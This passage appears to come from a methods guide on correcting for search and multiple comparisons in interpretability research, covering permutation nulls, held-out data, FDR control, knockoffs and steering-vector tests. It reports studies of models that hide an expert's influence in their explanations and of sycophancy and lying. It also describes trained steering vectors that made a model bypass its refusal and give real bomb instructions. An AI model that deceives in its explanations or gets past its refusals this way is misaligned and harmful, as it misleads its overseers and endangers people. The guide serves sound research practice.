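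| Pipelines tried | False positives, fixed-pipeline null | False positives, selection-matched null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each row is based on only 25 to 30 simulated studies. In the last row, 24% is 6 false positives in 25 studies, and 4% is 1 in 25. The 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 9% to 45%. If the true rate were 5%, six or more false positives would occur about once in 800 times, so the inflation is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time, and pipelines that share the same data should do so somewhat less often. The 4% is no more precise, and the exchangeability argument is a better reason than this simulation to trust the selection-matched null.

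The fixed-pipeline null failed because its threshold was too low. With eight pipelines, its 95th percentile was an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.719 when Alve repeated the selection. This difference hardly matters when a result is very strong. In a real study that used wrist movements to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls, the AUROC was 0.928. None of 23 reruns came near it under either null, so both gave a p-value of 0.042, the smallest possible with 23 reruns.

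Sometimes a fixed-pipeline null is almost bound to reject. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looks for attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that check whether a word has appeared before. It picks four of the 144 heads for their high selectivity, which measures how much more they attend to repeated words than to others. It then compares their average with those of 10,000 random groups of four, none of which matches it (*p* < 0.0001). But these were the four highest-scoring heads, so none of the 17 million possible groups of four has a higher average, and pure noise would have produced the same p-value. The gap in the scores is better evidence, since these four all score above 30 and the other 140 score 1 or below.

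A null can also repeat some of the choices and leave out others. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), four heads of the model Gemma 4 31B, identified by removing heads and measuring the damage, were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a text-copying score. Shuffling the scores among the heads gave a p-value of 0.0013. When the null also allowed for picking the best of three scores and the best of three cut-offs, the p-value rose about tenfold, to 0.0133. The overlap still looks real, but the evidence for it is weaker.

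Leaving the search out of the null can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines the claim that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when one handles images and the other text. Studies of this claim often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more tries. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which text went with which image, applied the same shuffle to all layers, and found the best match again. In simulations, the score was still inflated when they corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the best one.

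After the full correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of whether two models place the same items close together stayed at about 0.85. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the search, because the correction also removed a bias that makes wider models look more alike.

### A search through 1,089 places in one model

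In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for places inside the language model Mistral-7B where the arrangement of demographic groups matches their differences in opinion. The study covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu. For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani measured how far apart their answers were in Pew surveys and how far apart the model's activations for them were at each place. The score for a place was the correlation between the two sets of distances. Robbani scored 1,089 places: 1,024 attention heads, 32 feed-forward blocks, and 33 points along the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

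To measure how high the best score could be by chance, Robbani shuffled the group labels on the survey side, recomputed the scores of all 1,024 heads and kept the highest, repeating this 2,000 times. Depending on the type of group, the highest correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, with a 95th percentile of 0.34 to 0.46. The best of 1,024 heads can therefore reach a correlation of 0.4 with no signal, even though that value might look respectable for one head fixed in advance.

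The real winners did better than this for all six types. Robbani also estimated how much of each winner's score would remain on held-out data, both by choosing the head on three wordings of the prompt and scoring it on a fourth, and by choosing it on half of the groups and scoring it on the other half.

| Groups defined by | Best head as selected | Held-out wording | Held-out groups | p-value from the maximum test |
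|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | < 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.0155 |

(The maximum test left out a few race groups with missing data, which raised the best scores in the last three rows by 0.02 to 0.04.)

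The permutation test provides evidence that some head carries a signal, but it doesn't correct the winning head's score, so the held-out columns are needed too. The winner's curse was mild for education and income and severe for race and religion, where between a third and a half of the correlation disappeared. Both columns have limits. A new wording is still compared with the same survey answers, so some of the luck carries over, and choosing the head on half of the groups makes it harder to find the best one.

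The result for race and religion is doubtful for two other reasons. Its p-value is 0.09 after correcting for the six types of group, and it failed the same test on all three versions of a second model, while the other five types passed every time.

Robbani also singles out head 16 in layer 11, whose correlations across the six types range from 0.33 to 0.67. According to the paper, it survives a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads in every type. This can't be right, because with 1,000 permutations the smallest valid p-value is about 0.001, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives more than 1. A better check is to compare the head with the best heads on shuffled data. In five types its correlation is above 0.46, the highest of their 95th percentiles, though only just for race and ideology. Its correlation of 0.33 for race and religion is below even the lowest of those percentiles.

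### What to randomise

Shuffling labels is only one way to remove an effect. Each kind of randomisation leaves different things intact, so each null tests a different hypothesis.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of examples or groups | The activations | Can this search find any link between labels and activations? |
| The two sides of each matched pair, or the sign of their difference | Which examples belong together | Does the change shift the result consistently in one direction? |
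| Which head has which score | The scores | Do two rankings of heads agree more than chance would allow? |
| Directions in activation space | The model and the prompts | Does this direction do more than an arbitrary one? |
| The model's weights | The architecture and the inputs | Does the result depend on what the model learned? |

The nulls in the last two rows are selection-matched only if the researcher searches the random directions, or the untrained network, as hard as in the real case. One random direction, or one look at an untrained network, is not enough.

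Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched the small language model Pythia-410M for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They used matched pairs of prompts, one with a high count of one symbol and the other with a low count. To build the null, they ran 99 trials, in each of which they swapped the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half and repeated the entire search. Each time, they ranked all 384 heads, shortlisted 192, tested each of those individually, kept 48, built up a set from these one head at a time, and measured the effect of the final set. No trial matched the real result, so the p-value was 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 trials. They calculated that the chance of a null trial matching it could still be as high as 3.7%.

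The method worked for only one of the four symbol orders studied. In the other three, the order and count fully determined the prompt, so there was only one distinct pair to swap. Repeating that pair adds rows to the dataset but no new information.

Two nulls can also lead to different conclusions about the same result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models often followed the expert but rarely mentioned this in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encode which option the expert had named, then tested whether editing the activations along them affected the explanation.

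In the model with the largest effect, the fitted direction clearly had more effect than a random one drawn to match the spread of the activations. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted again, the new direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Fitting apparently tends to find influential directions even when the labels are meaningless. The random direction was not fitted, so someone who compared only with random directions would have attributed all of that influence to the expert's choice.

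### How the null can go wrong

*Part of the real data survives the randomisation.* Alve divided the participants into cross-validation groups with similar shares of people with depression. The first version of the test kept those groups while shuffling the labels. The null results then averaged 0.471 instead of about 0.5, which made the real result look better. When Alve formed new groups from each set of shuffled labels, the average rose to between 0.49 and 0.50. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a null built inside a pipeline has the same leaks as the pipeline, so a control that switches off only one step can miss inflation from the others.

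A randomisation can also remove too much. If deceptive transcripts are longer than honest ones, shuffling the labels breaks their link with both length and deception, so a detector that responds only to length will pass the test. One remedy is to shuffle labels only among transcripts of similar length. Another is to subtract the rival explanation's contribution from the score. Robbani did this for the possibility that the model merely reflects similarities between the words for each group. For education and income, this reduced the correlation of head 16 in layer 11 from 0.67 to 0.35.

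*The randomisation treats related data as independent.* In a second experiment, Robbani replaced the model's activations for one group with those for another, one layer at a time, and measured how far its predicted survey answers moved. Each type of group had 240 results, from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. Flipping the signs of the 240 results independently gave p-values below 0.05 for four of the six types, even after allowing for the choice among 32 layers. But the 20 results from one pair involve the same two groups, so they tend to rise and fall together. When Robbani flipped each pair's 20 signs together, the lowest p-value for any type was 0.066.

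Ignoring such blocks can be a worse mistake than ignoring the search. In Alve's simulations with no real effect, a test that treated every week of a person's data as independent gave false positives 70 to 80% of the time. Shuffling whole blocks controls the error rate, though *Multi-level block permutation* notes that this reduces power somewhat because fewer arrangements are possible.

Attention heads are also grouped by layer, and some layers contain more influential heads than others whatever the task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore shuffles heads only within their own layer when testing whether the same heads matter for sycophancy and for lying. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

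*The search is easier on one side.* A researcher who tries 400 settings on the real data but only the default settings on the shuffled data will get null winners that are too weak. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the same shortlist sizes, stopping rule and maximum number of heads in every run. Eftekharizadeh checked that scrambling had not made the directions harder to fit, and compared the sizes of the edits. In a fourth model, one effect passed the planned test, but the real and scrambled directions had changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain some of the result.

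An open-ended search has to be written as a rule before anyone can repeat it. "We tried prompts until one worked" could become "try up to 50 prompts and stop at the first that scores above 70%". On data without an effect, this search will usually try all 50. Writing a rule also addresses Rubin's point that such a search has no fixed number of tests, because building the null requires only the rule. AI agents are easier to rerun than people, since a fresh copy can start with the same instructions and budget and no memory of the real results. The null will still be wrong if the agent notices that the data are scrambled and searches differently.

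*The researcher made choices before fixing* A. Robbani describes head 16 in layer 11 as fixed in advance, but acknowledges first noticing it because it kept appearing in the top ten for different types of group, a step that no shuffle repeats. Later tests on a second model provide partial support, since they found a different head that plays a similar role for five of the six types. As Alve points out, rerunning *A* can't correct for choices the researcher made while developing *A* and looking at earlier results. Only preregistration or data that played no part in those choices can do that.

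## Use held-out data and corrected thresholds when the search cannot be repeated

If a search takes too much time or compute to rerun, or nobody can write it down as a rule, the researcher can still use several less demanding safeguards, which differ mainly in what they require. Splitting the data requires no record of the search, corrected thresholds require a p-value for every candidate, and knockoffs require a statistical model of the candidates.

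### Split the data before searching

The researcher divides the data into a selection set and a confirmation set, and searches the selection set as freely as they like. They then commit to the winning candidate and a test, and run that test once on the confirmation set. A candidate's luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to the confirmation set, so the confirmation score needs no correction for the breadth of the search.

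Suppose a researcher has 500 requests and 100 steering directions, one of which adds 10 percentage points to the refusal rate while the other 99 do nothing. The researcher picks the best direction on 250 requests and tests it on the other 250. The real direction scores highest on the first half about 73% of the time. When it does, it passes a test at the 5% level about 94% of the time, so the researcher confirms it in about 68% of searches. Testing the top five directions on the second half, each at the 1% level, raises this to about 74%.

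Testing all 100 directions on all 500 requests with a Bonferroni correction would detect the real one about 88% of the time. Splitting the data is less sensitive here because each step uses only half the data. But the corrected test is valid only if those 100 tests were the whole search, whereas splitting also accounts for reworded prompts, dropped runs and unrecorded analyses.

### Held-out data wears out

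A confirmation set loses its value once its results influence the search. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half of the points in a holdout set. Their analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both the training half and the holdout half, but 50% on fresh data. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

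Even a pass-or-fail answer reveals something about the held-out data, and an exact score reveals more. Ten pass-or-fail answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and the researcher might have chosen a different eleventh test after each sequence. A safe correction therefore multiplies the p-value of the eleventh test by 1,024. If the researcher had agreed to stop using the held-out data after a second failure, only 11 sequences of ten answers would have allowed an eleventh test, and the multiplier would be 11.

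Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If a candidate scores about the same on the training and holdout halves, the analyst sees only the training score. Otherwise the analyst sees the holdout score with random noise added. This prevented the overfitting in their simulation, although they used lower settings than their proof requires. The algorithm can check a very large number of candidates, but it must stop once too many of them have revealed overfitting.

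Most researchers will find it simpler to keep a second confirmation set that nobody opens until the end. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly suggests that scientists generate hypotheses on one set by any method and use the holdout only to confirm them before publication.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

Without fresh data, researchers can require stronger evidence from the data already used. Under the Bonferroni correction, they compare each of the *K* p-values with *a*/*K*, where *a* is the acceptable chance of any false positive.

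Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with *a*/*K*, the next with *a*/(*K* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni, however much the candidates overlap, and never finds fewer effects. The table applies both methods to the five smallest p-values from a search through ten steering vectors, with *a* = 0.05. The last column is for the Benjamini-Hochberg method, described below.

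| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0600 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni accepts one vector and Holm accepts two.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), 7 of the 16 main tests were significant before correction and 6 after Holm's method. The paper notes that its corrections cover only the tests it reports.

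### Benjamini-Hochberg and the false discovery rate

Sometimes a researcher wants a shortlist for further study and can tolerate a few mistakes in it. They can then control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. To keep the FDR below a target *q*, the Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *kq*/*K*, and accepts every candidate up to that rank. In the table it accepts four vectors, including the third, whose p-value is above its own cut-off, because the fourth meets its cut-off.

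The guarantee holds on average over many searches, so a particular list may contain more false discoveries than the target. The weakest entries on the list are more likely to be false than the strongest. A researcher making a claim about one particular vector should therefore use Holm's method. Benjamini-Hochberg also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. For other kinds of dependence, the researcher can divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 2.9 for ten tests.

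The method works only if the list includes any non-significant results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* applied it to all 18 combinations of six models and three interventions, and 14 remained significant. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied it at 5% to 30 headline results that were already significant, leaving out marginal cases. All 30 remained significant, but this was almost guaranteed because the cut-off for the last rank is the full 5%, so a list made up entirely of p-values below 0.05 always passes. The paper calls this check "a weak sieve" and gives more weight to the Holm and Bonferroni corrections it made within each group of tests.

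It is sometimes unclear which tests belong on the list. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) tried three definitions of the list, with 27, 95 and 153 tests. Of its 17 headline conclusions, 12 were the same under all three.

### Knockoffs

Researchers now often search for mechanisms among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activity. Many of the features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

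SAE features often overlap, so a feature may correlate with a label only because a related feature does. Knockoffs address this by giving each feature an artificial rival:

1. Generate a copy of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and copies together.
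3. For each feature, compute *W*, the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold *t* at which (1 + the number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) divided by the number with *W* ≥ *t* is at most *q*. Select the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of clear losers estimates how many of the clear winners are false. With 40 winners and 3 losers, the estimated share of false winners is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

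In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. This step didn't use the labels, so it didn't inflate the results. At a target of 10%, the method selected 129 features. If its assumptions hold, at most about 13 of those should be false on average.

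The main assumption is that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, with correlations estimated from the same sentences. SAE features don't follow one, since they are zero much of the time, and one of the top ten was active on only 5% of inputs. *IPAD* (2018) warns that estimating the distribution from the data usually breaks the swapping property, and *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which approximate copies still control the rate in large samples. Enkhbayar doesn't show that the SAE features meet such conditions, so the actual rate may exceed the 10% target.

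The paper also reports that the selected features had an average *W* 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rest. This is weak support, because splitting any list of numbers at a cut-off produces a gap between the two groups' averages. The other 383 features aren't necessarily noise, since the method may have missed them. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, an association with sentiment doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

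Knockoffs are poorly suited to finding only a few features, because the 1 in the formula means that a 10% target requires at least 10 selections and a 5% target at least 20. Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 small at a 5% target in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. Ablation tests found six features, while knockoffs with a normal distribution found none. If the knockoffs used the same target and the usual threshold, they could not have reported only six.

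### Confidence sequences

Testing the data repeatedly as they come in is also a kind of search. When there is no real effect, a researcher who tests after each of ten equal batches of data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, built so that all of them contain the true value with a probability of, say, 95%. The researcher can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies such sequences to experiments that change a model's internal activations. The simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, divides the allowed error *δ* among all sample sizes, giving *δₙ* = 6*δ*/(π²*n*²) to size *n*. The interval extends √(ln(2/*δₙ*)/(2*n*)) on either side of the average. With *δ* = 0.05,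 this is 0.095 after 1,000 runs, compared with 0.043 for an interval of the same type with the sample size fixed in advance.

A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible true value, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out every value for which it does. In one of Asiaee's experiments, restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered most of its ability to choose the right name in a sentence. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

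Neither version corrects for the number of components tested. Asiaee warns that "uncorrected intervals are optimistic" when a researcher scans *K* components and picks the best-looking one. The paper offers three remedies: give each component an error allowance of *δ*/*K*, stop sampling components that are clearly worse than the leaders, or use a version of FDR control that permits repeated looks at the data. It recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected intervals.

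The first remedy widens the intervals only slightly. With 100 components, the simple interval after 1,000 runs goes from 9.5 to 10.6 points either way. There is then a 95% probability that all 100 intervals contain their true values, so the winning component's interval is valid too.

Khera's ablation tests used the third approach. They measure evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect, however long the researcher continues testing. Reporting six of 89 features at a 5% target requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297.

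### A feature can survive selection and still have the wrong label

Corrected thresholds can show that a feature is associated with a concept, but researchers often also claim that the model uses the feature to handle that concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tested how often the second claim holds when the first does. It trained four SAEs on two small Pythia models, using 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to label the features, and 20% to test what the features do.

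Each feature's label was the next token (a word or part of a word) that was most over-represented when the feature was active. Between 605 and 1,453 features per SAE exceeded the threshold of four times the token's usual frequency. The researchers took the 150 features with the strongest over-representation from each SAE, 600 in total. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions of the labelled token got worse by more than its other predictions did. They ran the same test on control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

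Ablation supported the label for 45% of the 405 features that could be compared, against 0.5% for the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does. It also rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless candidates, such as random directions, although these were easy to reject. But more than half of the labels that passed on enrichment had no support from ablation. Stricter selection would not have helped much, since ablation supported only 55% of the labels among the ten most enriched features.

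A failed ablation test doesn't prove a label is wrong. On the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions built to influence the labelled token, but on the larger model many of these directions had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 30% failed both tests. The researchers also made seven changes to the analysis after seeing a first result of 46% against 7%, so the final figures are not a clean confirmation. The changes lowered the rate for the controls but hardly affected the rate for the selected features.

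Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why more data of the same kind may not settle such a claim. Ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies along the directions in which its activations naturally vary, but an intervention can push the activations in another direction. Two functions can agree on every observed activation and still respond in opposite ways to that push, so no score based on ordinary prompts can distinguish them.

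In one example, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. The example was chosen afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results agree. Across four models, when removing a feature had an effect, predictions from a linear fit to ordinary activations got the direction right in only 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91 to 97%.

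A claim about an intervention therefore needs interventions on held-out data, as when *ObserverBench* (2026) ablated its chosen attention heads on 256 separate prompts.

### A held-out test covers only what was held out

If all the prompts come from one template, testing on a held-out half shows only that the result extends to other prompts from that template. To claim more, the researcher has to hold out whole templates, topics or sources. Even ten thousand held-out prompts can't show whether the result extends to other models if they were all run on one model.

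The *Null Controls* study split its data by article, which exposed labels that depended on a single article. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had labels too rare in the test set to test, and 118 of these shared the label "send", from the name Townsend. "Send" occurred 140 times in one article in the labelling set and never in the test set. A random split of passages would probably have put parts of this article in both sets, making the features look easier to confirm. If all 191 count as failures, the support rate falls from 45% to 31%.

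The result also depends on the type of intervention. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between images in both the full and reduced networks. The two networks gave the same answer 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A narrow interval around the 99% figure would not show how often the networks agree when more values are swapped.

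Training an SAE from a different random seed can produce different features, so the dictionary is another source of variation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test for this that matches each feature to one in a second SAE, ablates both, and compares the changes in the model's output.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the researcher can still do:

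1. If the whole search can be rerun with the effect removed, use a selection-matched null to test whether there is an effect. Use held-out data to estimate its size.
2. If the search can't be rerun but untouched data are available or can be collected, fix the candidate and the test, then use those data once.
3. If there are no fresh data but the list of candidates is complete, use Holm's method for a claim about a particular candidate and Benjamini-Hochberg for a shortlist. Knockoffs suit a long list of overlapping features whose joint distribution the researcher can model well.
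4. If the list is incomplete as well, no correction can be relied on. Report the result as a candidate for a new test.

A researcher who wants to check the results as they come in should use a confidence sequence for the test in step 2 or 3, with *δ* divided by the number of candidates still being tested.

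## Test a steering vector that was found by search

A common way to build a steering vector is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). To build one for sycophancy, a researcher writes pairs of texts that share a question and differ in the answer. One answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the token that carries the answer. If these are *h*ᵢ⁺ and *h*ᵢ⁻ for pair *i*, the vector is the average difference over *n* pairs:

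*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻).

While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds *cv* to the activations at the same layer. The number *c* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative *c* steers the model away from the behaviour.

The calculation is only an average, but each choice around it can become a search.

| Choice | How a search can enter |
|---|---|
| Concept | Build vectors for several behaviours and report the one that responds best |
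| Examples | Try several sets of pairs or prompt formats |
| Layer | Build and add a vector at every layer |
| Strength | Sweep *c* over a range, with both signs |
| Token position | Read the activations, or add the vector, at different tokens |
| Metric | Score answers by probability, by accuracy or with a judge |
| Seed | Repeat the run with new random numbers and keep the best |

These choices multiply the number of vectors a search can try, but the vectors often perform similarly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven prompt formats and found that they produced vectors with different directions but about equal performance, which tended to work on the same behaviours. Trying all seven would therefore inflate the best score less than seven independent tries would.

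### Two real grids

In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) describe an art installation in which a language model endlessly continues a sea story by Joseph Conrad while a steering vector moves the prose between calm and storm. They tried 28 layers with 8 strengths each, or 224 settings, and generated 20 passages per setting. They kept eight settings that gave coherent text and covered the range from calm to storm, instead of reporting the single best one.

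The installation itself included a second search. For every new passage, the system wrote one candidate at each of the eight settings and kept the one closest to the target storminess, as measured by a probe (a simple model that reads the activations). The probe scores of the chosen passages correlated with the target at 0.96, compared with 0.80 when the system always used a single steered candidate and 0.36 for prompting without steering. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the 0.96 is circular, because the same probe chose the passages and scored them. When the artist rated shuffled passages in isolation, the correlation was 0.88 for the eight-candidate method and 0.29 for prompting. Steering seems to work better, but prompting had only one try per passage, so the single-candidate result of 0.80 is a fairer comparison with prompting.

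In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods on three models. For methods that add a vector, they tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. This gives about 54 settings with non-zero strength in a 32-layer model. They discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then chose the remaining setting that performed best on validation data. They split each dataset in advance, using 40% to build the vector, 10% to choose the setting and 50% for the final test.

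The 10% can be a small sample. For hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, it contains 94 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The best of 54 settings could easily look several points better than it is. This doesn't inflate the final result, which comes from 474 other questions, but it can lead the researcher to choose a poor setting.

### Vectors picked by eye

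Some searches find vectors first and identify the behaviours afterwards. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, posted in 2024, introduces a method that trains a vector of fixed length at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and a person then reads the outputs to see what each vector does.

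In one experiment, the author trained 32 vectors, at right angles to one another, on a single prompt asking how to make a bomb. Most of them only reworded the model's refusal. Of the four interesting ones the post discusses, two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it give real instructions.

This supports the claim that such vectors exist, since anyone can read the outputs. It is weaker evidence about what the vectors represent, because the author had no fixed definition of "interesting" and might have reported different behaviours. Tests on other prompts strengthen that evidence. Subtracting one of the vectors that produced real instructions made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes. In a smaller model, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem raised accuracy on other problems from 11% to 63%, which is hard to attribute to luck unless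 there were very few problems.

The post also reports that random vectors of the same length usually only reword the output. But the trained vectors were optimised to have a large effect, so they should change the output more than random ones whether or not they represent anything meaningful. A better test would mix the trained vectors' outputs with those of random vectors long enough to change the text just as much, then ask a reader who doesn't know which is which to pick the interesting ones. Luis Alvarez's story of the real histogram hidden among simulated ones describes the same kind of check.

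Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, used this training method to find many vectors with the same effect, each at right angles to the others. Readers suggested that each vector might contain a little of one true "write code" direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with any single direction add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors align equally with the "write code" direction, each has a cosine with it of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. This is very small, since two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, but a long vector could still have a useful component in the "write code" direction.

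The vectors had to be long, and they stopped working when shortened from 20 units to 7. One reader found that different code vectors added at layer 8 produced nearly parallel activations at layer 16, whereas random vectors did not. The layers in between apparently turn many different added vectors into similar activations. Finding one vector that makes a model write code is therefore poor evidence that it is the model's only code direction.

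### Why one random vector is an unfair opponent

Researchers often compare the winning vector with one random vector of the same length, added at the winning layer and strength. Suppose the real vector has no effect, and a researcher scores it at 224 settings, using 20 yes-or-no answers per setting, each with a 50% chance of "yes". If the settings are independent, the best one will typically score 16 out of 20, while the random vector will typically score 10. The real vector appears to be 30 percentage points better because its score is the highest of 224, while the random vector was scored only once.

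Testing more random vectors at the same setting doesn't solve the problem. Each has a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more in a single try, so about one of 199 will do so, and the p-value will be about 0.01. If each random vector is instead scored on its best of 224 tries, nearly three quarters will reach 16, and the p-value will be about 0.74.

A single random vector also doesn't show how much random vectors vary. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the researchers used one fixed random vector at the same six strengths as the real one. They chose the layer by how well a probe predicted the next event in a story, so that choice didn't inflate the steering result. But they chose the model by its response to steering, piloting two models with 30 stories per condition and continuing with the one that responded as intended. The final sample of 100 included the 30 pilot stories, so about 30% of any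 luck in the pilot carried over into the final result.

### The matched test and its cost

To test the real vector fairly, the researcher scores it and 199 null vectors at all 224 settings, using the same prompts, the same scoring rule and, if there is one, the same filter for incoherent text. The researcher then compares the real vector's best score with the best score of each null vector. Those 199 best null scores form the selection-matched null.

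The real vector is built separately at each layer, so each null vector also needs a version for every layer. If the null comes from shuffling labels, the researcher should swap the same pairs at every layer to preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers. Drawing an unrelated random direction at each layer could give the null more distinct chances to score well than the real vector had, making the test too strict.

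Scoring 199 null vectors at 224 settings each takes 44,576 evaluations. At 20 answers per evaluation, the model writes 891,520 answers. Using 19 null vectors reduces the number of evaluations to 4,256, but the p-value can't go below 0.05. A coarser grid may be a better way to save computation. With every fourth layer and every second strength, there are 28 settings, and 199 null vectors need 5,572 evaluations. The researcher must then test the real vector only on the same coarse grid.

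### Choose the layer on separate data

Another way to avoid most of the computation is to choose the layer and strength on validation prompts, freeze them, and compare the real vector with 199 null vectors on new prompts. This takes 224 evaluations for the search and 200 for the test. In the example above, the useless vector's high score came from luck, so it would get about 10 out of 20 on the new prompts, like the null vectors.

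The comparison still isn't quite even. Any vector disturbs the model, and the size of the disturbance depends on the layer and strength. Tuning these for a random vector on the validation prompts might also increase its effect on new prompts. The frozen test shows whether the real vector has an effect, but it may overstate how much of that effect depends on the vector's direction. To check, a researcher could tune 19 random vectors on the validation prompts as thoroughly as the real one, then test them all on the new prompts.

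It also helps to choose the layer or strength by a rule that does not depend on the behaviour being tested. The researcher can then apply the same rule to every null vector with little extra work.

### SteerCheck: equal side effects and three nulls

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, used such a rule for the steering strength. They fixed the layer at 28 and tested a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They scored it on 128 questions by how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers, measured in logits (the raw scores the model converts into probabilities).

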